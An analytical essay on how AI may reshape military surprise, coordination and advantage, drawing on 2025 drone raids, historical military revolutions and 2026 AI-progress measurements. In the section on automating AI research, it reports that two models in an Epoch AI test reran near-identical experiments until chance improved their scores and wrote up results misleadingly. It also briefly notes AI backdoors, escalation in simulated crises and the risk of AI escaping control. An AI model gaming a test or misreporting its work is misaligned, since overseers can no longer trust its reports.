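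A simpler limit may matter more in both cases. If a decoy matches a real launcher in everything the sensors measure, no amount of computing can tell them apart. The attacker then needs a new sensor, a spy, or enough weapons to hit every suspected launcher.

Even perfect sight might not prevent surprise. At Cannae in 216 BC, the Romans could see almost all of Hannibal's army but misjudged what he intended to do. The Modern War Institute describes how he arranged his army so that they would attack its weak centre, then closed in on them from both sides with his stronger troops. Better cameras won't reveal an enemy's intentions, though AI may help to predict them.

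### Two raids in June 2025

Ukraine attacked Russia's bomber bases on 1 June 2025, near the end of Fogelman's quarter of a century. President Zelensky said preparations took more than 18 months. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's SBU releases fresh video of Operation Spiderweb, teases 'new surprises'* describes how the SBU, Ukraine's security service, moved small drones and wooden cabins into Russia by truck. A team prepared them in Chelyabinsk, near an office of the FSB, Russia's security service. Trucks then carried the cabins, with the drones inside, to places near the bases, where the roofs opened by remote control.

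The raid used 117 drones, each with its own human pilot, according to Axios' *How Ukraine's "Spiderweb" ensnared Russia* (2025). AI had a supporting role. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* reports that AI algorithms helped drones that lost their signal continue on their planned routes.

One of the five attacks failed. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the weapons meant for the Ukrainka base exploded on the way there. Accounts of the damage at the other four differ. The Security Service of Ukraine has claimed that it destroyed 41 aircraft, but Euromaidan Press reports that it also described some of them as repairable. American officials told Reuters that about 20 had been hit and about ten destroyed.

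Israel opened its war against Iran in a similar way twelve days later. According to Israeli officials, agents had smuggled drones and other guided weapons into Iran and set up a launch site near Tehran. On the night of 13 June these weapons attacked missile launchers and air defences, while about 200 Israeli aircraft bombed other targets. Iran was expecting talks with the United States two days later, and several of its senior officers and nuclear scientists died in their homes. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had helped sort through the information used to choose targets.

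The attack in Iran resembled the Dene attack on the Inuit camp at Coppermine in 1771 in most respects. In both cases, the attackers studied the target for a long time, approached unseen, and struck while the enemy was unprepared. In Iran, drones also disabled the defences before the main force arrived.

Ukraine's raid was new because its pilots could use cheap aircraft to attack bases thousands of kilometres apart all at once, without being there. Such a raid used to mean risking a party of soldiers at each base. Saboteurs have often attacked airfields and radars from behind the lines, but Israel's operation was new mainly because the saboteurs' drones helped open the way for a modern air force. Israel could then exploit the surprise for days, while Ukraine had no larger force ready to follow its drones.

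Both raids show that surprise was still possible in 2025, even though drones watched almost every movement along the front line in Ukraine. Armies concentrate their sensors where they expect the enemy. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* notes that people had thought some of the Russian bases were too remote for Ukraine's long-range drones.

The plots against Russia and Iran are weaker evidence about what advanced AI will do, because neither country is known to have had AI that could search for them. Over many months, the planning left traces such as truck hire, border crossings and phone calls. An AI that compared these traces might have detected something odd, but it would also have raised many false alarms about trucks on ordinary business. States that want this protection from surprise attacks may have to watch their own citizens as closely as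 armies now watch a battlefield.

### Why armies delegate

A commander's attention and the speed of messages have limited coordination. Ten units make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so no general can personally arrange how each unit should help each of the others. Armies solve this with ranks and staffs. Each officer directs a few subordinates, while staff officers condense the reports going up and add detail to the orders going down. People in this traditional system collect, compare and interpret information by hand, one step after another (US Army War College Press, *Fighting with Data*, 2026), and each step takes time and loses some information.

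Many Western armies therefore practise "mission command", in which senior officers explain the goal and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The idea regained favour in the United States after 2012, partly because central control had failed to keep up with events in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to War on the Rocks.

RAND's report predicts that AI will lead neither to a single machine directing everything from headquarters nor to swarms making all their own decisions, because mission command solves a problem of information as well as one of brainpower. A unit at the front and its headquarters each know things the other does not. AI would make both cleverer without removing this difference.

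This is convincing where communications are bad. If every unit could instantly send headquarters everything it saw, a sufficiently capable machine there would have all their information and could direct them itself. But in war the enemy jams radio links, and units often keep silent to avoid being found. Central control may therefore be tighter where links are good, as with a country's own air defences, than where they are poor, as with troops or drones deep in enemy territory.

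AI could also improve mission command in a way that has no close human equivalent. Subordinates have to guess what their commander would want when their orders don't cover a situation. If the same model worked at every level, each copy could probably predict fairly well what the others would do, even without radio contact. But the copies would also make the same mistakes, so an enemy who learned to fool one could fool them all.

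The Chinese military has a political reason to care about this choice. RAND (2026) finds that some Chinese military researchers want to give junior commanders more freedom, while the leadership in Beijing wants to keep central political control. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 Chinese military articles. It describes a hope that AI will help the army, navy and air force work together, and suggests that China may also use AI to make up for weaknesses in its commanding officers. If Beijing trusted software more than it trusted junior officers, it could speed up local decisions without giving those officers more freedom.

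All of this depends on secure networks, the subject of RAND's fourth competition. At present an attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while a defender has to protect every line. The report suggests that AI could help defenders more than attackers in the long run by writing software with fewer flaws. But armies will still run a lot of old software for many years, and the AI itself gives attackers something new to break into. An enemy who took over the program that guards a network could get into everything on it. An attacker might not even need to break in if false data were enough. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) describes data corruption as a possible military strategy.

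### AI agents in military staffs

Military staffs already use AI in their ordinary work. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that NATO's version of the Maven system became fully operational in August 2026, and that about 550 people had used it in exercises at one of NATO's training centres.

The US Air Force has compared software with human planners more directly, giving both the same kinds of battle problems in a series of experiments called DASH. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said in September 2025 that the software had drafted ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human team took about 16 minutes to draft three. Some of the software's plans would not have worked, for instance because they relied on a type of sensor unsuited to the weather, an error that an officer in a hurry could easily miss.

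The software soon improved. In the second experiment it made errors about as often as people did. In the third, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best system's plans were workable, compared with 48% of human plans. These figures come from the service developing the tools, and they measure whether experts thought a plan could work, which is easier to achieve than beating an enemy. Still, the rapid drop in errors weakens the argument that AI will matter little because its plans contain silly mistakes.

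In 2025, Jensen and a colleague at CSIS tried several ways of organising a staff around AI agents, using scenarios in which China blockades, bombards or invades Taiwan. They preferred having officers and agents keep revising the plan together, which would give people more influence than merely approving the finished plan. Annett and Giordano similarly argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that by the time a machine presents a particular strike for approval, it is far too late for meaningful human control.

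Wang and colleagues report that Chinese military writers worry about "information cocoons", in which commanders see only what the system has selected for them. They also worry about scarce data, hidden backdoors and officers who understand AI poorly. These military writers paid little attention to the danger that AI might escalate a war or escape control, although language models escalated readily in Payne's simulated crises.

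The most impressive evidence that AI agents can coordinate comes from civilian work. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that large teams of its agents can share long tasks, such as writing a computer-checked mathematical proof. The agents have to divide the work, build on each other's results and keep many details consistent, which is much of what a military staff does.

But the agents had a proof checker to verify each step, and they could retry any step that failed. Nobody was jamming their messages or planting false results. A military staff may not learn for days whether its plan is working, and the enemy will try to mislead it in the meantime. The mathematical result should therefore transfer best to military work that a computer can also check, such as whether convoys will have enough fuel or whether two flights will cross the same airspace. Such work takes up a large share of a staff's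 time, but it doesn't include the decisions that generals find hardest.

### Which principle AI changes more

AI will probably change coordination more than surprise. Surprise depends on hiding from an enemy who is searching, and AI helps both the hider and the searcher. The advantage may shift back and forth as each improves, and it may differ between a field in Donetsk, an ocean and a city full of trucks. Either side could gain a large advantage for a time, but there is no good reason yet to expect either to keep it.

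Unlike surprise, coordination is limited largely by what happens within an army's own headquarters. An army that can plan in seconds what used to take a quarter of an hour gains something even if its enemy does nothing. The enemy can undo some of that gain by jamming links or corrupting data. It can also buy similar software, and then both armies will coordinate better but neither may gain much relative power.

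Better coordination would also make surprise attacks easier. Ukraine needed 117 pilots and more than 18 months of planning to attack five bases. If AI agents could fly the drones and do most of the planning, a state might attack a hundred bases at once with little more human effort, although someone would still have to get the trucks across the border.

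## What earlier military breaks looked like

Both sides of the dispute appeal to history, often to the same events. Those who expect AI to change war suddenly can cite the tank and the atomic bomb, while sceptics can cite inventions that failed to transform war as expected. Published counts of such cases measure different things, so they don't readily settle the dispute.

### Ten revolutions and six false alarms

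Krepinevich (1994), a defence analyst who worked under Marshall at the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, counted "as many as ten" military revolutions since the fourteenth century in *Cavalry to Computer*. His list starts with the archers and pikemen who displaced armoured cavalry. Then came siege artillery, sailing ships armed with heavy guns, cannon-resistant fortresses, musket drill, Napoleon's mass armies, railways and rifles, steam-powered metal warships, interwar tanks, aircraft and radios, and finally nuclear weapons. That is about one revolution every 60 years overall, or one every 30 years between the 1790s and 1945.

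The total depends on how he groups the changes. He counts tanks, aircraft and radio as one revolution, although he calls them "revolutions", and counting them separately would bring the total to twelve.

Krepinevich's definition of a military revolution requires a large change, often a tenfold rise or more in the effectiveness of armed forces, but the change can be slow. The move from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships qualifies even though it took about half a century. He compares a revolution to water freezing, because the change may build slowly before commanders recognise that their old methods no longer work.

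Greenwood reports that Stephen Biddle, by contrast, listed six inventions that military thinkers had expected to change war more than they did: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb.

All of these except dynamite are also part of one of Krepinevich's revolutions. Both lists can be right, because an invention may change war a great deal and still fall short of predictions. Between the world wars, many people thought that bombing cities would end a war within days or weeks. Bombers became a major weapon, but Germany fought on through years of bombing.

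Even together, the two lists can't show how often a promising technology leads to a revolution, because Krepinevich chose successes and Biddle chose disappointments. In *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, Hundley (1999) guessed that there had probably been as many failed revolutions as successful ones. Hundley also used a different test, counting a change as a revolution if it made a core skill of a dominant force obsolete or created a new core skill. The machine gun passes that test in its own right because it ended the manoeuvring of massed infantry in the open.

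### Measuring jumps in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to make the counting less subjective. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured each jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose the record for a type of machine was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only five years, so the jump is 95 years.

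AI Impacts examined 38 trends in areas such as ship size, explosives and bridge spans. Twenty of them had at least one sudden jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. These larger jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years of data in each trend. Because the researchers deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

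Four of the ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) involved weapons or military aircraft: the Paris Gun of 1918, a converted bomber that crossed the Atlantic in 1919, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental ballistic missile. The table compares how the three counts treat some military developments.

| | Krepinevich | Biddle's six false alarms | AI Impacts |
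|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Revolution | Included | Jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power by weight |
| Aeroplane | Part of a revolution | Included | Jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic |
| Breech-loading rifle | Part of a revolution | Not included | No jump in rate of fire |
| Paris Gun | Not included | Not included | Jump of 227 years in the altitude an object could reach |
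| Napoleon's mass army | Revolution | Not included | Not studied |

In 1918, a German cannon called the Paris Gun shelled Paris from about 120 kilometres away. Its shells broke the altitude record by a huge margin, but the gun made little difference to the war, which Germany lost that year. Napoleon's army transformed European warfare without a comparable leap in any weapon. A leap in a weapon's physical performance is therefore a poor guide to whether war will change.

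Whether a change counts as a break also depends on the trend line used. If one expects steady or exponential growth, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped more than ten years ahead of trend eleven times between 1637 and 1876. If one assumes that growth was itself accelerating towards a limit, there were no such jumps. Likewise, people who already expect AI progress to accelerate could see a sharp rise as normal when others would call it a break.

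The 1919 flight shows how a steady trend can produce a sudden jump. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic without stopping. Once one could, the record speed for a crossing rose to about four times that of the fastest liner. Finding enough of a rival's missile submarines to prevent retaliation is a similar threshold, so sensors could improve for decades before it mattered for a first strike.

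### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest technological jump in military history. By Grace's account, the best explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT by weight to about twice as powerful over roughly a thousand years. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, even counting the weight of the whole bomb.

The jump does not appear in cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives rough costs, in 2014 dollars, for one ton of TNT or the equivalent.

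| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT or equivalent |
|---|---|
| TNT in 1920 | about $10,500 |
| One more early atomic bomb | about $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | about $111,000 |

These estimates are weak, partly because the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb, but they don't suggest that nuclear explosives were suddenly cheap. The new capability was destroying a city with one aircraft. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hardest for improvements there. This explains the cost figures better than it explains why the weapons were a surprise, since a few years earlier even most physicists had not thought them possible.

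Strategy changed more slowly. Bernard Brodie reportedly said, on hearing of the atomic bomb, that everything he had written was obsolete. Robert Jervis later gave a more precise argument for a nuclear revolution. Until nuclear weapons existed, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's society. Once both superpowers had arsenals that could survive a first strike, the loser of a war could still annihilate the winner. Jervis concluded that war between the superpowers had become extremely unlikely and that each would avoid even minor provocations.

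This revolution required two secure arsenals, so it could not have happened in 1945. Krepinevich estimates that it took about fifteen years to develop the weapons, the missiles to carry them, and the doctrine and organisations for using them.

Payne replies that less changed than Brodie and Jervis thought. States had threatened to punish their enemies long before 1945, and afterward they still tried to blunt attacks by hiding their weapons and protecting them with concrete. Leaders still bluffed, worried about their credibility and misread each other. Khrushchev misjudged how the United States would react to missiles in Cuba, and in 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed the Soviet Union. Leaders also could not be sure that the officers in immediate control of the weapons would act as intended.

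These examples answer Brodie well, because they show that much of the older thinking about threats and error still applied. They weaken Jervis's argument much less, because it relies on leaders being uncertain and fallible. A leader who might misjudge a crisis has more reason to stay out of one when a mistake could destroy the country. Payne himself accepts that nuclear weapons discouraged provocations above some ill-defined level. He mostly describes how leaders think, while Jervis describes what their countries can do to each other. A defence planner in 1960 needed to know that what countries could do to each other had changed.

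### Why the American monopoly did not bring domination

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but it did not come to dominate the world in that time. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

One reason is that America had very few bombs at first. AI Impacts cites a count of nine built by the end of the 1946 tests, of which four remained. Each was equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT, for a total of about 80,000 tons. The Allies had dropped more than two million tons of bombs on Europe during the war, and Germany had surrendered only after armies overran it. Four atomic bombs could have killed a great many people, but the Soviet Union had just survived a far more destructive invasion, and its army was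 in the middle of Europe.

Manufacturing caused the scarcity more than science did. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's money went on building factories and producing the material for the bombs. The American stockpile then grew, but so did the Soviet project, helped by spies inside the American programme. Krepinevich points out that the Soviet Union built a rival nuclear force fairly quickly despite a much smaller economy and the cost of rebuilding after the war.

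The American government also had little wish for another great war. It never tried to use its nuclear monopoly to the full, so the monopoly is only a partial test of what a decisive advantage would allow. A more ruthless government with several hundred bombs in 1946 might have obtained much more. Even so, a weapon that was thousands of years ahead of the trend by one measure gave the United States a four-year lead, and for the first part of that time it had too few bombs to be sure of winning a war.

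### The Gulf War of 1991

Forecasters of decisive advantage often cite the Gulf War because the result was so one-sided. According to Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), 795,000 coalition troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands in about six weeks and lost 240 people. Their loss rate, fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, was less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in its invasions of Poland and France.

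Almost nobody predicted how low coalition casualties would be in the 1991 war. The best published forecast was about three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Experts expected too much from new weapons in Biddle's six false alarms, but too little in 1991.

The war began with nearly six weeks of bombing, followed by about 100 hours of ground fighting. In the best-documented battle, 73 Easting, an American unit of nine tanks and twelve lighter armoured vehicles attacked a Republican Guard position and destroyed 69 armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, and Iraqi fire had destroyed one American vehicle and killed one crew member.

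The usual explanation is better technology. Aircraft with precision weapons wrecked the Iraqi army before the ground attack began, and American tanks could then see and hit the survivors from too far away for Iraqi crews to fire back.

Biddle found that the first part does not fit the record. The bombing destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks in the area, but less than 24% of the Republican Guard's. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived, and crews in at least 600 of them fought back. The entire German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944, yet inflicted heavy losses.

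Superior tanks can't be the whole explanation either. The US Marines mostly used tanks from the 1960s, which lacked the heat-sensing sights, new armour and larger guns of the Army's tanks. The Marines faced some Iraqi armoured divisions that fought back, and still lost fewer tanks than the Army did.

Iraqi incompetence is not a sufficient explanation either, because other armies had fought just as badly without losing by nearly this margin. Biddle therefore thinks the result required both Iraqi errors and new coalition technology. For example, the Republican Guard had piled sand around many of its tanks instead of digging them in properly, so American gunners could see where to aim. A less capable attacker might not have fully exploited such mistakes. Biddle thinks that against a defender who had not made such mistakes, the coalition's losses would probably have reached or exceeded what planners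 had feared.

The Marines are also a problem for this theory. They fought in older tanks, so if new technology was essential, they should have suffered more. The theory could still hold if air support, which everyone had, made up for the older tanks. Biddle also used a detailed computer reconstruction of 73 Easting to test what would have happened under different conditions. As he says, simulation is not reality, and its results depend on its designers' assumptions about combat.

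### What became of the lead

Krepinevich did not count the Gulf War as a revolution. American forces had used no radically new doctrine or organisation, and they had dropped about as many laser-guided bombs in the 1972 air campaigns over Southeast Asia. He compared the war with the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where nearly 500 British tanks broke the German line within hours but the British had no plan to exploit the gap. He thought both gave an early glimpse of methods that armies had yet to work out.

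NIDS's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, from the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, reports that many American officials came to believe the United States could achieve its aims largely from the air. They drew this conclusion from the intervention in Bosnia and from NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia, which led Serbia to give up Kosovo. Bosnian and Kosovar forces had been fighting on the ground in those wars, but this did little to change the officials' view.

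The United States still had a large lead when it invaded Iraq again in 2003. According to Lawfare, China and Russia have since narrowed it by building their own networks of sensors and precision weapons. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, who could not build such networks, evaded the American ones by relying on hidden roadside bombs.

Military superiority also had political limits from the start. The 1991 ceasefire let Iraq keep flying armed helicopters, which Saddam Hussein used to help crush the uprisings that followed. A U.S. Air Force history puts the number of Shia killed at about 20,000. The coalition had won one of the most lopsided victories in modern history and achieved its stated aim of freeing Kuwait, but Saddam stayed in power for another twelve years.

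### Colonial conquest

Colonial wars produced equally one-sided results, which people often attribute to the machine gun. Hundley compares two battles between British and Zulu armies in 1879. At Isandlwana in January, the Zulus virtually wiped out a British force that had no machine guns. At Ulundi in July, a British force defeated the Zulus with four Gatling guns, which were early hand-cranked machine guns. Hundley describes the two British forces as similar in size, which would make the comparison nearly a controlled experiment.

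The British defeat at Isandlwana and their victory at Ulundi differed in more than machine guns. At Isandlwana, about 1,800 troops and African auxiliaries, spread out and without fortifications, defended the camp against some 20,000 Zulus. At Ulundi, more than 5,000 fought in a tightly packed square, with artillery as well as Gatlings. The Zulus had also lost thousands of men between the two battles. On the night after Isandlwana, about 150 British soldiers at the mission station of Rorke's Drift held off more than 3,000 Zulus from behind walls of biscuit boxes and grain bags. They had no machine guns, only the same breech-loading rifles used at Isandlwana.

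So the weapons were necessary but did not guarantee victory. 150 men with spears could not have held Rorke's Drift, but good rifles were not enough for troops who let a much larger army get close to them in the open.

The battle of Omdurman, fought in Sudan in 1898, was even more lopsided. A British commander, Herbert Kitchener, led about 25,000 men against some 50,000 followers of the Khalifa, Sudan's ruler. More than 10,000 of the Khalifa's men died, mostly as they charged across open ground in daylight against machine guns, artillery and rifles. Kitchener's army had 48 dead. But Kitchener could fight there only because his engineers had built a railway across the desert to supply him, and about two-thirds of his soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese.

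Disease had little to do with either of these victories, but it mattered a great deal in the Americas. At Cajamarca in 1532, 168 Spaniards captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa and killed thousands of his attendants. Horses, steel and surprise explain the Spanish victory that afternoon, but the empire of perhaps ten million people fell also because an epidemic and a civil war had already weakened it and many local allies helped the Spanish fight it.

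Ethiopia shows how such an advantage could end. Its government bought modern rifles and artillery from European suppliers and was able to gather and feed an army of about 100,000. In 1896 that army destroyed a much smaller Italian invasion force at Adwa.

### How long the leads lasted

Krepinevich argues that the advantage from a military revolution has become shorter-lived, and he finds no competitor that kept a monopoly for long in the two centuries before he wrote. The table includes some of his examples and adds the two cases from 1945 and 1991.

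| Advantage | How long it lasted | What reduced or ended it |
|---|---|---|
| English archers over French cavalry | About a century, with interruptions | French artillery |
| Siege guns over castles | About a century | Low, thick-walled fortresses |
| Napoleon's army over its rivals | At least ten years | Rivals reorganised their armies |
| HMS *Dreadnought* over the German navy | About four years | Germany built similar battleships |
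| German armoured warfare | A few years | The Allies learned the same methods |
| American nuclear monopoly | Four years | The Soviet bomb |
| American precision weapons over Iraq | At least twelve years | Iraq never caught up |

The last row shows that leads have not steadily become shorter. After the Soviet collapse, no rival had both the money and the motive to compete with the United States immediately, so its advantage lasted longer than Britain's or Germany's had. Colonial powers kept their advantage for generations over societies that could not make or buy modern weapons. Krepinevich cites the historian Geoffrey Parker's argument that the West's global dominance between 1500 and 1800 was a military revolution on the largest scale.

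Leads also lasted longer when they depended on something slow to reproduce. England had built up its pool of archers over decades of war with the Scots and Welsh, and a competent archer needed years of practice. By contrast, a rival that had seen a new battleship work could build its own in a few years. Great powers that could afford a new weapon and understood how to use it usually had it within a decade.

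A brief military advantage can be enough to win a war. France fell in six weeks in 1940, although the French and British had about as many tanks as the Germans, of similar quality. The Soviet Union was hardly better prepared the following year, and Germany had much the same advantage over it. The Soviets survived largely because they had room to retreat and factories beyond the Germans' reach, so they could absorb greater losses while they adapted.

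None of these advantages let one state dominate all the other great powers for long. Napoleon and Hitler came closest, but their victims formed coalitions, learned the new methods and won. States that were first with an advantage also did not always stay ahead. France built the first fast steam-powered battleship and the first fleet of seagoing ironclads, but Britain overtook it each time because the British had more money to spend on their navy.

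Siege artillery is the best example of a self-reinforcing advantage. In the fifteenth century only rich rulers could afford many cannon, which they used to subdue weaker neighbours and rebellious nobles. This brought in more revenue to buy more cannon. Krepinevich calls this "a kind of snowball effect" and thinks it helped create the centralised monarchies of France and Spain. The effect slowed in the sixteenth century, when new fortresses could hold out against artillery for months or even years, but by then many of the smaller powers that might have built them no longer existed.

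## How fast an AI lead could become a military lead

A lead in AI could compound, as the lead in siege guns did, but only if the leading state can turn better models into stronger forces before its rivals have similar models. In late 2026 rivals were matching new models within months, while armies still took years to field most new weapons.

### From a better model to a stronger force

A better model strengthens an army only after people have used it to design something, tested the design, manufactured it, trained troops and worked out how to fight with it. AI helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

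| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculations, code, comparing thousands of variants | Measurements that nobody has made yet |
| Testing | Planning trials, analysing results | Flying prototypes, firing live rounds, facing real jamming |
| Production | Factory planning, control of robots | Building plants, getting materials and chips |
| Training | Simulators, individual teaching | Exercises in which whole units practise together |
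| Doctrine | War games, draft plans | Learning what works, persuading people whose jobs would change |

Speeding up one step of weapons development helps only so much if the other steps stay slow. Suppose a new weapon takes eight years, with two each for design, testing, production, and training troops to fight with it. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls only to 6.2 years, and even instant design would leave six. To get the weapon in one year, a country would have to make the steps eight times faster on average. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of progress in a decade therefore requires both automated scientists and robots that can build factories.

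Cheap drones show that production can be slow even when the science is easy. Scharre (2026), in Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future*, writes that Ukraine makes four million drones a year while the US Army was acquiring 50,000, although the American economy is 140 times as large. Small drones use technology from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates, and the Pentagon does not want to depend on China. Its 2023 Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced hundreds. Better AI would not have helped much, because the designs already existed.

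Governments can sometimes equip their militaries quickly. The Pentagon spent years underinvesting in vehicles that could survive roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but once Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them a priority in 2007, it fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half. Even that was six times as long as the best downloadable AI models now take to catch up with the best commercial ones.

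Software needs no production line, so an army could send a better planning program to every headquarters in a day. But the army would still have to test the program and learn when to trust it. Plummer wants independent teams to try to break any AI system, including by jamming and deceiving it, before it helps select or attack targets. He also says most of the Pentagon's computing consists of 1970s-era mainframes and separate service networks that cannot safely run advanced models.

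### How fast the models are improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Another year at that rate would increase this tenfold, to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

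The trend has become steeper. METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025. It warned that its estimates for the longest tasks were uncertain because it timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

Models do less well on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Some military work, such as checking whether a missile's guidance code is correct, is like the tasks models do well, but deciding which missile to build for a war ten years away is more like designing a good test, where success is also hard to check.

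*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison mixes different kinds of task, so the exact ratios may not mean much, but a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of any job.

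The forecast of decisive advantage depends most on AI that can do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both wrote up their results misleadingly.

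Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training did better but still did not match its results, so carrying out the idea was difficult too. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast and recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

AI can speed up research long before it can do the whole job. METR examined this from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.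 In response, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. They now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

Twice the usual speed is much less than the forecast of decisive advantage requires. If AI doubled the speed of weapons research too, a six-month head start would give only six extra months of progress, compared with four and a half years at Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up. The debate is therefore mostly about whether the acceleration will continue and spread from computer code to laboratories and factories.

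### How quickly rivals catch up

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the best of these are roughly what any well-equipped army could have. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the day a closed commercial model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's developers published its weights a month earlier, and it grows each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

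Raschka's figures cover only publicly available models, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A state with access to a company's unreleased models could therefore have a longer lead than the figures show.

Open models are further behind in hacking, which matters more to armed forces. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) compares the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

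One reason for the short lag is "adversarial distillation", in which a company trains its model on a better model's answers. Scharre thinks this lets Chinese companies copy American gains despite having fewer advanced chips. Distillation works best when the leading company sells access to its model. If a government kept its best system secret, the system would be harder to copy this way, but the government would have to protect it from spies.

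A country that copies a model still needs computers to run it. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. Most of this hardware serves ordinary customers, so a government would need to take over some of it to gain the full military advantage.

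### What a three-month lag is worth

The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in ability that a given lag produces. If time horizons double every *D* months and a rival is *L* months behind, the leader's time horizon is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the rival's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an open-model lag of about 4.4 months and a ratio of 1.74, which together imply a doubling time of 5.5 months. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would give a ratio of about 2.3.

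| Time horizons double every | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 6.5 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.5 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | about 90 times |

Scharre calls a lag of a few months "essentially technological parity". Hendrycks and Khoja consider a similar lag but think the first country to automate AI research could leave the other far behind. Their conclusions differ because they are considering different rows of the table. The bottom row is hypothetical, and nothing measured in 2026 was close to it.

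Even a large ratio in the table does not measure relative fighting power. A model that can work alone for eight times as long as another might design a slightly better drone, or it might find a flaw in an enemy's network that the weaker model would never find. How much an army gains depends on whether the extra ability lets the model do tasks that the weaker one cannot do at all.

A country whose army adopts AI faster can also overcome a rival's short lead in models. Suppose one country gets a model three months before its rival but takes 36 months to build a new kind of unit around it, while the rival takes 30. The rival's unit will be ready three months earlier. This is why Scharre thinks being first to adopt a new tool matters more than being first to develop it. He cites Biddle's finding that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military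 technology, so most armies had to win by using similar equipment better.

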